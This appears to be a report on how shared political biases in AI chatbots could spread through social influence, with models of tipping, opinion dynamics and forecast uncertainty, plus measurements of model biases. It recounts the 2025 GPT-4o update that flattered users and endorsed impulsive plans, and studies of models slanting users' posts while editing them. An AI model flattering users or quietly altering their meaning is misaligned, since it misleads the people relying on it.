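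In 2001, the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf added a reward for matching other people's choices to a standard model of choice. Even the simplest version of their model can have more than one stable outcome if that reward is large enough. Bisin, Moro and Topa (2011), in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, fitted a model of this kind to data on teenage smoking. They estimated that students strongly influenced each other, both within schools and within smaller groups of friends, and found that multiple stable outcomes were widespread. The estimates suggest that the same school could have had many smokers or few, but they depend on the model being right, because nobody observed one school in both states.

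### Signals that everyone knows everyone has seen

Rewards for matching also change how much weight people give a shared source. In *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002), people want their actions to be close to both the truth and what others do. Each person has private information, and everyone also sees a public signal, such as a central bank's forecast. People give the public signal extra weight because it helps them predict both the truth and what others will do.

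The weight on the public signal is

α/[α + β(1 − r)]

where α is the precision of the public signal, β is the precision of the private information, and r, between 0 and 1, is the importance of matching others. If the two sources are equally precise and matching does not matter, people give the public signal half the weight. If r = 0.8, they give it five-sixths. An error of 5 points in the public signal then shifts the average action by 4.2 points instead of 2.5.

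That effect is larger but still proportional. The weight doesn't depend on the size of the error, so doubling the error doubles the shift in actions. The shift can never exceed the error. The extra weight could cause a jump only in a population that already had a threshold.

A chatbot's answer also fits this model only in part. Millions of people may receive much the same answer, but each reads it alone and may not know that others got it too. Once users know that everyone is consulting the same system, they can use its answer to predict what others will do. A shared bias could therefore gain influence as the system becomes better known, even if its answers stay the same.

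The best-known dispute about the model is whether publishing more information does harm. Morris and Shin concluded that it can if people also have private information. Svensson (2005) replied in *Social Value of Public Information* that the model actually favours transparency. According to the model's formulas, a more precise public signal leaves people further from the truth only if it is less than one-eighth as precise as their private information. This matters a good deal for central banks, but it doesn't change the model's finding that people give extra weight to a public signal.

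### Birth rates, mobile phones and applause

Researchers can rarely observe people's thresholds directly, but strong imitation should have a detectable effect on how quickly a change happens. Michard and Bouchaud (2005), in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, looked for this effect using a threshold model borrowed from the physics of magnets. In their model, people's choices between two options depend on their own inclinations, a slowly changing outside push and what others are doing. As in the calculation with dollars, a jump becomes possible when imitation is strong enough relative to the differences between people.

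Their test uses the rate of change, which rises to a peak and then falls over the course of a trend. Without imitation, halving the peak's width should double its height, because the same total change must happen twice as fast if it takes half the time.

Imitation changes this relation. Let ε be the small amount by which imitation falls short of the strength needed for a jump. The slope f/(1 − Jf) then has a peak height proportional to 1/ε, and it stays close to that peak only while participation is within about √ε of the steepest point. Moving participation that far takes a push of roughly ε × √ε = ε^(3/2), which sets the width of the peak. The height should therefore vary as the width to the power −2/3, so halving the width should raise the height by a factor of only 1.6.

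Michard and Bouchaud studied birth rates in 12 European countries from 1950 to 2000 and the number of mobile phones in five countries from 1994 to 2003. They also used recordings of applause from 22 performances in the same Paris concert studio, before two audiences of about 1,000 people. Discarding noisy or unusual recordings left 17 endings to compare.

| Data | Measured exponent | Prediction with strong imitation | Prediction without imitation |
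|---|---|---|---|
| Birth rates | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Mobile phones | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Applause | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.67 | 1 |

(The paper's abstract gives the exponents for births and phones the other way round.)

All three results are close to the prediction for strong imitation, but they are less decisive than their small error margins suggest. The phone result uses data from five countries, and errors of around 20% in a typical height or width were comparable to the scatter of the points. Errors in the measured widths would also flatten the fitted line, so an exponent of 1 could look closer to two-thirds. Michard and Bouchaud concede that no single example is particularly impressive and rely on the agreement among the three. They had a fourth dataset, on crime in US states, but the states were too alike for a test.

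In their review *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007) found that physicists had produced a great many social models but paid very little attention to checking them strictly against data, which is a reason for caution about the whole field.

Even taken at face value, the results on births and phones are evidence for large multipliers but not for jumps, since both changes were smooth. However, Michard and Bouchaud point out that companies could sell phones only so fast, which would have smoothed out any jump. Only applause changed abruptly. Some applause took more than ten seconds to stop, but the fastest endings were as sudden as the room's acoustics allowed anyone to measure. The same audience could produce both kinds of ending, so whether a jump occurs seems to depend on the occasion as well as the people.

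### An experiment that controlled the thresholds

In laboratory experiments, researchers can set the rewards directly. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, recruited 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, and divided them into 54 small societies, nearly all of 20 people. In each round the computer paired players at random, and each player chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Preferences then gradually switched to green, with each player who still preferred blue having a 10% chance of switching per round, according to Efferson's (2021) commentary on the experiment, *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*. After enough rounds, nearly everyone would have earned more if the whole society had moved to green.

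Players paid a penalty if their partner chose the other colour, and the penalty was larger when more of the society was choosing that other colour. This made it expensive to go first. Let b be the benefit of choosing the colour one prefers, p the maximum penalty and q the share choosing green. If the penalty rises in step with the share on the other side, a green player meets a blue player with probability 1 − q and then pays p(1 − q), for an expected cost of p(1 − q)². A blue player's expected cost is pq². The difference is p(1 − 2q), so someone who prefers green does better by choosing it once

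q > 0.5 − 0.5b/p

The researchers called this value the tipping threshold. A larger benefit lowers it and a larger penalty raises it.

Some players will switch earlier because they expect to speed up the change. Andreoni and colleagues represented this expectation as the number of rounds each player thought their own switch would save. For plausible values, the model predicted that societies would almost always change if the tipping threshold was below 35%, and almost never if it was much higher.

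| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Societies of ten people | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Bonus for early leaders of change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
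| Opinion poll in round 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |

The model's much-quoted 96% success rate comes from the first four rows, where it correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of 24 societies. The researchers estimated players' expectations from the same experiment, which makes a good fit easier, but the model also predicted well when they estimated the expectations from half the conditions and tested it on the rest.

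The fitted values help explain why the outcomes divided so sharply. They imply that only about 1% of players who preferred green would choose it before anyone else did when the tipping threshold was 43%, compared with more than half when it was 30%. Changing the payoffs therefore lowered the tipping point and greatly increased the number of instigators.

The results in the last five rows are harder to forecast from payoffs alone. All 30 of those societies had the same 43% threshold as the baseline, where no society changed, yet 16 of them did. With a single poll, five in six societies changed, compared with none in six without it, presumably because the poll showed players that most others also wanted green. Andreoni and colleagues fit this result by raising their estimate of players' confidence in their own influence to several times the baseline level. The fit is good, but a forecaster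 would have needed to know beforehand how much confidence a poll creates.

The poll is in some ways the closest thing in the experiment to a shared AI system, since it gave everyone the same message without changing the payoffs. It was also accurate, and it arrived when most players already had a reason to switch. In the baseline societies, the pressure for change was strong because nearly everyone came to prefer green, yet the share choosing it never exceeded 20%, according to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a summary of the study. So when payoffs reward coordination, a population can stay put under a strong push and switch after a weak one, depending on what people believe about each other.

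Players could have made change easier by setting low penalties, but they set them high and raised them over time, apparently to avoid the cost of a messy transition. They were especially likely to raise them after losing money to a mismatch themselves.

### Differences that stop a jump halfway

At 5:00 in the morning on 3 September 1967, Swedish drivers switched from the left side of the road to the right. Efferson warns against treating this as a model for other social changes, because drivers care only about being on the same side as everyone else, they all want the same thing, and their preferences do not change. Andreoni and colleagues relaxed the last two conditions by letting players prefer different colours and change their preferences over time, but thresholds in their model still clustered around one value.

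Many real populations are divided into groups with different values. Efferson's example is mask-wearing in a pandemic, which some people made part of their identity and others deliberately rejected. Thresholds then form two clusters, and the population as a whole may have no tipping point.

Suppose, in the threshold equation, that half of a population has thresholds around 0.2 and the other half around 0.8, with a spread of 0.1 within each half and J = 1. The overall mean is 0.5 and the overall spread is 0.32, almost the same as in the similar population from the earlier table. A push of 0.05 raised participation in that population from 8% to 95%. Here the same push raises it from 2% to only 50%, because nearly everyone in the more reluctant half needs to see more people acting before they join. Bringing them in takes a push of about 0.12. The two populations would look nearly the same in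 a survey that reported only the mean and spread of thresholds.

The halfway jump starts with a push of only 0.023, less than half of what the similar population needed, because members of the willing half are so similar to one another. Division can therefore make a partial jump more likely and a complete one less likely. Forecasters who ask only whether a population will tip are likely to miss this. They should ask which groups have similar thresholds and how large those groups are.

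The halfway outcome also depends on the reluctant half waiting. Efferson considers it worse if the two groups define themselves against each other, so that one values a behaviour because the other avoids it. Persuading one group then strengthens the opposite norm in the other. In the threshold equation, J would be negative between the groups, and each convert in one group would push people in the other away from the behaviour.

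*Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which people differ in how they feel about doing more or less than others. The same intervention can set off tipping, achieve little or provoke a backlash, depending on the mix of these attitudes and how much people must give up to adopt the new behaviour. Tipping is easiest when they give up little and many of them dislike being better off than others. It is hardest when they give up a lot and mostly care about themselves or resent doing more than their share.

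Public support for a higher minimum wage is probably more like wearing masks than like driving on the same side of the road. People's views on it tend to follow their party's, and they gain little from agreeing with strangers about it. A chatbot that favoured a higher minimum wage might persuade many people in one party and few in the other, and some of those it persuaded could change their minds again if they came to see the policy as the chatbot's cause.

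## How do social influence and damping set the size of the effect?

A shared bias can shift a population's opinion by much more than its direct effect without causing an abrupt jump. People pass part of the shift on, others push back, and opinion settles at a new level. The size of the effect depends on how strongly people pass the shift on (the gain) and how strongly others push back (the damping), and forecasters rarely know either precisely.

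### An AI that edits what people post

Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled a social network in which an AI system edits posts before anyone reads them. They extended a standard model of opinion that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person starts with an innate opinion, and in every round forms a new opinion by averaging it with the posts of the people they follow:

new opinion = λ × innate opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts

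The weight λ is the person's stubbornness. Someone with λ = 0.3 gives 30% of the weight to their innate opinion and 70% to what they read.

The posts differ from what their writers think, because the AI has edited them. In the simple version of the model, a writer with opinion x publishes a post that expresses

mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the position the AI treats as neutral and m is the share of the writer's own opinion that survives the edit. With m = 1 the AI changes nothing. With m = 0.9 it moves every post a tenth of the way towards ν.

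Take an average opinion of 40 on the scale from 0 to 100, and an AI that treats 60 as neutral. With m = 0.9, the first edit moves the average post by 2 points, which is the one-off bias, B. If λ = 0.3, readers absorb 70% of that, so the average opinion rises by 1.4 points. In the next round people write from their new opinions, and the AI edits those posts too. Once the average opinion has shifted by D, the average post has shifted by mD + B, and readers again absorb 1 − λ of it. Opinion settles when

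D = (1 − λ)(mD + B)

Solving for D gives the ratio of the final shift to the one-off bias:

D/B = (1 − λ)/[λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

This holds when everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others. With m = 0.9 and λ = 0.3, the ratio is about 1.9, so the 2-point bias eventually moves average opinion by 3.8 points. With λ = 0.1, the ratio is about 4.7, and the same bias moves opinion by 9.5 points.

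The denominator equals 1 − m(1 − λ), so the gain is m(1 − λ), or 0.63 in the more stubborn population and 0.81 in the less stubborn one. The ratio is a little lower than 1/(1 − gain) because it compares the final shift with the change in posts. The direct effect on readers was only 1.4 points, so the multiplier, as defined earlier, is 2.7 in the more stubborn population. It is 5.3 in the less stubborn one.

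If people are stubborn enough, the final shift is smaller than the one-off bias. With m = 0.9, this happens when λ is above about 0.47.

Heavier editing moves each post further towards ν, but it also passes on less of people's influence on each other, which lowers the gain. If the AI moves posts a fifth of the way towards ν instead of a tenth, the one-off bias doubles to 4 points, but with λ = 0.3 the final shift rises only from 3.8 to 6.4 points. Average opinion cannot move past ν, however heavily the AI edits.

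### Amplification with a single resting place

Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that opinions in the simple version always settle at the same point, wherever they start. If everyone is equally stubborn, each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most the gain. At a gain of 0.63, opinions cover 99% of the distance within 10 rounds, and at 0.81 within 22. Because there is only one settling point, opinions can't jump to another, and turning off the AI returns everyone to where they would have been without it.

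The model never tips because it assumes that everyone keeps some attachment to an innate opinion and that each edit pulls posts closer together, which keeps the gain below 1. In the model, a bias can grow several times over without tipping, but this is not evidence that real populations never tip. The model also assumes that innate opinions never change. People who read edited posts for ten years might come to hold the shifted opinion as their own, and turning off the AI would then not restore the old one.

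The Twitter simulations relaxed some of these assumptions. The network had about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated the edits from posts rewritten by Gemma 3, a small Google model, without requiring them to follow a straight line. In the main comparison, 60% of users had the AI edit every post and the rest never used it. They ran each simulation for 100 rounds and repeated it 20 times with different random starting values.

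The ratio of 8.9 in the first section came from posts about abortion. The shift was larger when users were less stubborn, and largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results. Average opinion settled in practice, although some individuals could keep changing their minds.

A nonlinear edit could, in principle, allow a jump. Suppose the AI turns mild support into strong support and mild opposition into strong opposition, so that posts differ from each other more than their writers do. If everyone used the AI and had λ = 0.1, stretching differences near the middle by just over 11% would raise the gain there to 1. Opinion could then settle on either side of the middle. So a forecaster should ask whether an AI pulls posts towards one position or exaggerates what people already think.

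All of these shifts come from a model. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of users on a real platform to measure the effect across a network. Nobody has yet done such a study for AI editing.

### What multipliers have researchers measured in people?

The closest measurements come from Facebook's election-day messages, which had multipliers of nearly 6 in 2010 and about 3 in 2012. These are similar to the ratios in the opinion model, but they measure behaviour on a single day, not a lasting change of view.

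The 2010 experiment shows how much the multiplier depends on the message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*) assigned about 60 million users to see a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had already said they had voted. Another 611,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder. The reminder raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points with the pictures and by 0.00 points (standard error 0.28) without them.

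A chatbot's answer about the minimum wage doesn't appear beside pictures of the user's friends. If those pictures are what made Facebook users act on what they saw and talk about it, the multipliers from Facebook may be too high for a bias that people encounter in private.

Bond and colleagues also found that close friends influenced whether people voted, but they found no evidence that ordinary Facebook friends did. Close friendships made up 7% of all friendships on the site. Clicking an "I Voted" button spread much more widely. Ordinary friends accounted for an estimated 886,000 extra clicks, close friends for 559,000, and close friends of close friends for another million. A forecaster who measures what people post will therefore tend to overestimate how far a change in behaviour spreads.

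In 2012, Jones and colleagues separately tested two ways of showing the same message. A banner at the top of the page raised turnout by about 0.10 points for each close friend who received it. News feed stories about friends who voted had no detectable effect on turnout among the close friends of the people who saw them.

Users had about five close friends on average, so the part of the 2012 effect that came through friends was about 0.5 points. If that part is held fixed and the direct effect varies across its 95% interval, the multiplier ranges from about 2 to about 18. The Dartmouth students' multipliers for joining social groups were lower than either Facebook estimate. A forecaster without data on the case could reasonably start with a multiplier of about 2 and treat anything above 6 as unusual.

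### How damping lowers the multiplier

So far the only thing that limits the shift is people's attachment to their own opinions. Damping adds pushback from elsewhere. Let d be the amount of pushback that each unit of shift produces in the next round. Each round then adds g and removes d, so the multiplier satisfies M = 1 + (g − d)M, which gives

M = 1/(1 − g + d)

Damping of d = 0.4 cuts the multiplier from 10 to 2 when the gain g is 0.9, but only from 2 to 1.1 when g is 0.5. Damping also raises the gain at which a shift sustains itself from 1 to 1 + d, which is 1.4 here.

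Correcting a lean early prevents more of its eventual effect when the gain is high. Removing the lean after three rounds, counting the direct effect as the first, prevents 73% of the eventual effect when the gain is 0.9, but 12% when it is 0.5. A late correction leaves a larger shift, which at a gain of 0.9 takes between six and seven rounds to halve once the lean is gone. If the gain rises with the shift, as in the first section's invented rule, a late correction may not reverse the shift at all.

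Pushback that arrives late can also overshoot. Suppose critics and competitors react to the shift in opinion as it stood three rounds earlier, with g = 0.9 and d = 0.4. The shift first climbs to 3.7 times the direct effect, nearly twice its eventual level of 2 times. The delayed reaction then pulls it down to 0.7 times the direct effect, and it swings further before settling. In this simple model, the swings keep growing if the delay is four rounds or more. Someone who measured opinion during these swings could badly misjudge either the bias or the pushback.

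### The flattering chatbot that lasted five days

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* put the number of active users at 500 million, which makes this an unusually clear case of one bias reaching a very large population at once.

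According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night engineers changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. They began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. If a round of social influence takes a week, the company removed the push before the first round ended.

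The correction was quick because anyone could see the behaviour in a single conversation and post a screenshot. On 30 April, Willison (2025) called it a big story and said he had heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it.

OpenAI's checks before the release, though, had failed to stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway, without having tested specifically for flattery. One likely cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company had expected the update to be fairly subtle.

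A milder bias might have remained. OpenAI's trial compared users' ratings, preferences and usage, so it could not have shown what those users passed on to their friends. People who enjoy a biased answer have no reason to complain, and in this case their approval helped train the bias into the model.

A lean on the minimum wage would be harder still for users to notice, since each sees only a few answers and may agree with the lean. Comparing chatbots wouldn't help if they all leaned the same way. Someone who collects many answers can find a lean much more easily. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 125 of them give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point lean at the usual 5% significance level. A 1-point lean takes about 3,100. The harder problems are thinking to test for that particular lean and agreeing on what an even-handed answer would be.

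An unnoticed bias can last a long time. According to Tsirtsis and colleagues, LinkedIn's AI feature for improving users' posts was available for more than two years before the company withdrew it in 2026, although they do not attribute the withdrawal to bias. Duration can outweigh strength. A 20-point lean that lasts five days gives each regular user 100 point-days of exposure, while a 5-point lean that lasts a year gives 1,825. People get used to repeated messages, so the effects would probably differ by less than the 18-fold difference in exposure. But damping that depends on someone noticing the bias will do little against a mild one, and a forecaster should not assume that the speed of the GPT-4o correction is typical.

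### Do competition and users wash out the differences?

MacAskill and Davidson, whose claim about enormous aggregate effects opened the discussion, also give what they call the core counterargument to it. They write about AI character, meaning a system's stable dispositions, such as how honest or obedient it is. Their counterargument is in effect that damping is strong, and it has two parts.

Competition limits what companies can sell. A system that annoys customers, offends the public or refuses useful work will lose out to one that doesn't. Companies may end up with very similar systems, or let customers choose their system's character.

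Users' instructions limit how much an AI's character affects its work. If a task has a correct answer that someone can check, character makes little difference. A user who wants something unethical can ignore the AI's objections, divide the task into harmless-looking pieces, or retrain the model. MacAskill and Davidson give the example of an AI company dividing its computing power between safety research and making its systems more capable. An AI adviser may nudge that decision, but people will make it, and market forces and the leaders' priorities will matter far more.

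They accept that these pressures considerably narrow the possible effects, but they argue that the limits are loose. Companies with very different cultures can succeed in the same market, and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok already differ in meaningful ways. There may be only a handful of leading developers, copying one another, and change may come too fast for the market to eliminate choices that barely affect profits. They add that users often lack firm goals. Someone who asks an AI how to vote may have only weak views and would accept many kinds of answer.

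Another reply is that some changes matter a great deal but cost almost nothing commercially. Constitutional crises are rare, so customers' everyday choices do not determine how an AI behaves in one. Users may also tolerate a slightly irritating habit, such as encouragement to reflect on their values, because it isn't worth switching products over.

They also argue that early choices can shape later pressures, and that more than one stable outcome is possible. People used to AIs with ethical commitments may be horrified by one that helps with something unethical, while people used to AIs as pure tools may expect help with anything legal. In either case, companies will build what people expect. Regulation, training data and the use of one generation of AIs to develop the next could reinforce the early choice. Finally, they reply that governments will eventually make demands about how powerful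 AIs behave, and that working out acceptable terms in advance could prevent a chaotic transition.

The point about loose limits is the most relevant to mild biases. Competition corrects biases that customers notice and dislike, but a 5-point lean is not very noticeable, and many customers would not mind it. Competition can even strengthen a bias that customers enjoy, and MacAskill and Davidson suggest that market pressure may favour flattering AIs. Damping may therefore be close to zero for small biases and strong for large ones. Doubling a lean could then reduce its total effect, if the larger lean is corrected and the smaller one is not.

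Their case for several stable outcomes is weaker, and they claim only that such outcomes seem plausible. They cite past swings in attitudes to nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition to show that public opinion is malleable. But a large push or a high multiplier can also produce a large swing when there is only one stable outcome. Evidence for several would be an expectation that persisted after companies had changed their products, or two similar countries that had settled on different expectations.

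### Why uncertainty about the gain skews the forecast

Since the gain is hard to measure, a forecaster should use a range of values for it. Suppose the gain is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. This symmetric uncertainty about the gain produces asymmetric uncertainty about the multiplier. Lowering the gain from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the multiplier from 2 to 1.25, while raising it to 0.8 increases the multiplier to 5.

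The table gives the results for this spread and for a narrower and a wider one, with no damping.

| Spread of the gain | 5th percentile of the multiplier | Median | 95th percentile | Chance that the gain is 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.0 | under 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2 | 5.8 | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 2 | about 150 | 4.8% |

With a spread of 0.2 and a direct effect of 0.4 points, the median forecast is a shift of 0.8 points, with a 90% range from 0.5 to 2.3. The median is a better summary than the average, because the average depends on the highest gain the forecaster allows. If the forecaster excludes gains above 0.95, the average multiplier is about 2.5, but it grows without limit as that cutoff approaches 1.

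The chance that the bias causes a jump could be higher than 0.6%. A population whose gain was already 1 would be unstable, and the first small disturbance would probably have moved it long ago. If public support has been steady for years, the forecaster can largely rule out gains that high. A jump is more likely to come from a gain that starts lower and rises. Under the first section's invented rule, in which the gain rises by 0.125 for every point of shift, a direct effect of 0.4 points sets off a jump if the gain starts above 0.68. With a spread of 0.2, the chance of that is 18%, though this isn't an estimate for any real country.

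Climate scientists have argued about this skew for years. In Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, the question is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Without feedbacks the answer is about 1.2°C. Warming also melts ice and adds water vapour to the air, both of which cause more warming, so the total is 1.2/(1 − f). Their feedback factor f corresponds to the gain here. (They use the word "gain" for what is here the multiplier.)

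Climate models suggested a mean of about 0.65 for f and a standard deviation of 0.13. This gives a median warming of 3.4°C, with a 90% range from about 2.1°C to 8.6°C. Roe and Baker showed that the formula closely matched the skewed forecasts other researchers had published. They also showed that the uncertainty in the multiplier is approximately the uncertainty in the gain times the square of the multiplier. An error of 0.02 in the gain therefore changes the multiplier by about 0.08 when the multiplier is 2, and by about 2 when it is 10.

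Measuring the gain better is useful to a forecaster, even though they concluded that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do little to narrow the forecast. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, traced that conclusion to an unusual measure of uncertainty, the probability of warming between 4.5°C and 8°C, which barely changes as the spread of f falls from 0.2 to 0.1. By standard measures, such as the standard deviation, the uncertainty about warming shrinks at least roughly in proportion to the uncertainty about f. In the table above, halving the spread of the gain from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the 90% range from 4.6 to 1.5.

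In *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, Zaliapin and Ghil (2010) objected to the formula because it assumes that the feedback stays the same as the planet warms. That assumption is least safe when f is near 1. Adding a term for the change in feedback gives a finite answer even at f = 1, and the skew shrinks quickly as that term grows. In their analysis, a small disturbance can produce a very large response only when the system is at or near a tipping point.

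Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*, replied that the extra term in published climate models was almost ten times too small to remove much of the skew, and that in some models it made the skew worse. In *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment* (2011), Zaliapin and Ghil disputed those estimates and pointed out that the skewed result requires a broad, symmetric spread for f, which Roe and Baker had assumed rather than derived.

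Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, tested the assumptions one at a time. They measured skew as the distance from the median to the 95th percentile divided by the distance from the 5th percentile to the median. A symmetric forecast scores 1, and the original model scored 4. The largest skew-reducing change in feedback they found in published studies lowered the score only to 2.8.

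The same test can be applied to the minimum wage. With a fixed gain, a spread of 0.2 and a direct effect of 0.4 points, the score is 4.8. Now suppose the gain falls by 0.125 for every point of shift, perhaps because the people who are easiest to persuade change their minds first. The 95th percentile drops from 2.3 points to 1.5, and the score drops to 2.9. Even a starting gain of 1 produces a shift of only 2.5 points. The distribution is still skewed, but it no longer includes the extreme outcomes. In a society, unlike in most climate models, the gain could just as easily rise quickly with the shift, so a forecaster has to find out which way it changes before relying on it to limit the effect.

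Climate forecasts eventually narrowed. Using several lines of evidence, the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, now gives a best estimate of 3°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. The range still extends twice as far above the best estimate as below it. Forecasters of public opinion have far less evidence to combine, but they may have more time to act, since the largest shifts take the longest to build. Roe and Armour make the same point about extreme warming.

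Damping can reduce the risk more than better measurement can. If the gain has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, reliable damping of 0.4 lowers the median multiplier from 2 to 1.1 and the 95th percentile from 5.8 to 1.8. Halving the standard deviation without damping would lower the 95th percentile only to 3.0. But the damping has to work on biases as mild as the one being forecast, and the GPT-4o case is evidence only about a bias that users could see.

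## How alike are the biases of deployed AI systems?

The calculations so far assume that AI systems share a mild bias. Recent measurements mostly support this assumption for political topics. But the systems lean by different amounts, and on some issues one well-known chatbot leans the opposite way from the rest, so a forecaster has to check each issue separately.

### Nine models edit the same posts

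Tsirtsis and colleagues based their opinion model on an editing experiment. They gave nine AI models short human-written arguments and tweets on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to turn each argument into a post and to improve each tweet, while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Eight of the models were open-weight (anyone can download them), and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

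The researchers converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared this with the average embeddings of human texts for and against the topic to score the text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They combined five classifiers that work this way, which together identified the writer's stance correctly in 90% of the arguments and 87% of the tweets. The bias is the score after editing minus the score before. One feminist tweet went from 0.70 to 0.97, a bias of about 0.26. The score measures the classifiers' confidence in a text's stance, so an edit that only makes a vague post clearer also counts as bias.

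The main analysis left out edits that reversed the writer's stance, because few users would post them, but counting them makes the models easy to compare. On the minimum wage, the models turned between 8% and 27% of the opposing arguments into supporting posts, and reversed fewer than 3% of the supporting ones. On nine of the 13 topics, all nine models reversed stances more often toward the same side. If each of the five model families had an even chance of favoring either side, independent of the others, we would expect such agreement on fewer than one topic.

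Because the same classifiers scored every model, a flaw in them could look like a shared bias. For example, they might score polished prose as more supportive of whatever it discusses. But that flaw would not explain why all nine models shifted posts against the death penalty and most shifted them against atheism. When the researchers told Google's Gemma to hold conservative views, its bias on abortion weakened and then reversed, as it should if the scores measure real bias.

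The size of the bias varied much more than its direction. The smaller of the two Gemma models reversed 61% of the tweets opposing feminism, and GPT-5.6-luna reversed 19%.

The researchers also asked each model to write a statement about each topic. The opinions in these statements correlated with the editing biases at 0.41, so they account for only about a sixth of the variation in those biases. Atheism was an exception, because the models wrote favourably about it but tended to slant other people's posts against it when editing them. A forecaster who asked chatbots for their opinions would have got the direction of this bias wrong. In one case, a model turned a mock proof that God is impossible into a comment about people limiting God's power.

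### One line in Grok's instructions

Grok, xAI's chatbot, powers the "Explain this post" button on the social network X. X publishes the instructions behind the button, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce it. They ran 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts through their copy five times each. Each reply contained three claims, and another AI model sorted the 1,170 claims by stance.

For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated measurements, the estimated gap in support was 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

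The instructions contain four guidelines on content, and the researchers removed each in turn. One asks for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is internet slang for boldly unconventional). Adding that line to the other three widened the gap by 20 points. Without it, the gap was not statistically significant.

The audit covered only one topic, using posts from 2016. Still, all nine models in the editing experiment shifted abortion posts in the pro-choice direction, while this product leaned in the opposite direction, mostly because of one sentence. A company can evidently cancel or reverse a lean without retraining the model, and tests of the underlying model would not reveal the change.

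### Six chatbots before a Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested the models behind six chatbots popular in Sweden. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and had another model rate each text from −2 (wholly against the proposal) to +2 (wholly in favour). They then measured how similar each pair of models was in which proposals their texts supported more.

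Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral and ChatGPT had average correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 with the other models, while Grok's average was 0.63. Grok was more supportive of making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (1.2, against an average of about 0 for the other five). It also opposed a third legal gender, which the other five favoured.

Two models can have highly correlated biases that differ in strength. ChatGPT gave mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok gave mostly one-sided support on 50. The prompts probably exaggerated that support, since even the "neutral" ones included requests such as an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. The exaggeration matters less for the correlations, because they depend on how the proposals compare with each other.

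The Swedish team took its writing tasks from *IssueBench* (2025), which had found even closer agreement among eight models from late 2024. The least similar pair differed by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. *IssueBench* did not include Grok or Claude, so the difference between the two results doesn't show that biases have become less alike since. Its models disagreed most clearly over Chinese politics, where the Chinese model Qwen was more favourable than the others. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar split between DeepSeek and most other models. Earlier studies had not covered most of its 24 issues, and all nine models leaned the same way on only eight of the 24. Models may therefore agree less in general than they do on the familiar controversies.

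### Shared mistakes and similar answers

Researchers have also looked for similarity outside politics, where they can often check whether answers are correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined models that grade text. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared the wording and meaning of answers to open-ended requests, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions.

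| Study | Measure | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models | Same wrong answer when both err | 60% | 33% if models pick wrong answers at random |
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models | Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 13% if models pick wrong answers at random |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Items that all nine judges got wrong | 5.1% | Under 0.1% if errors are independent |
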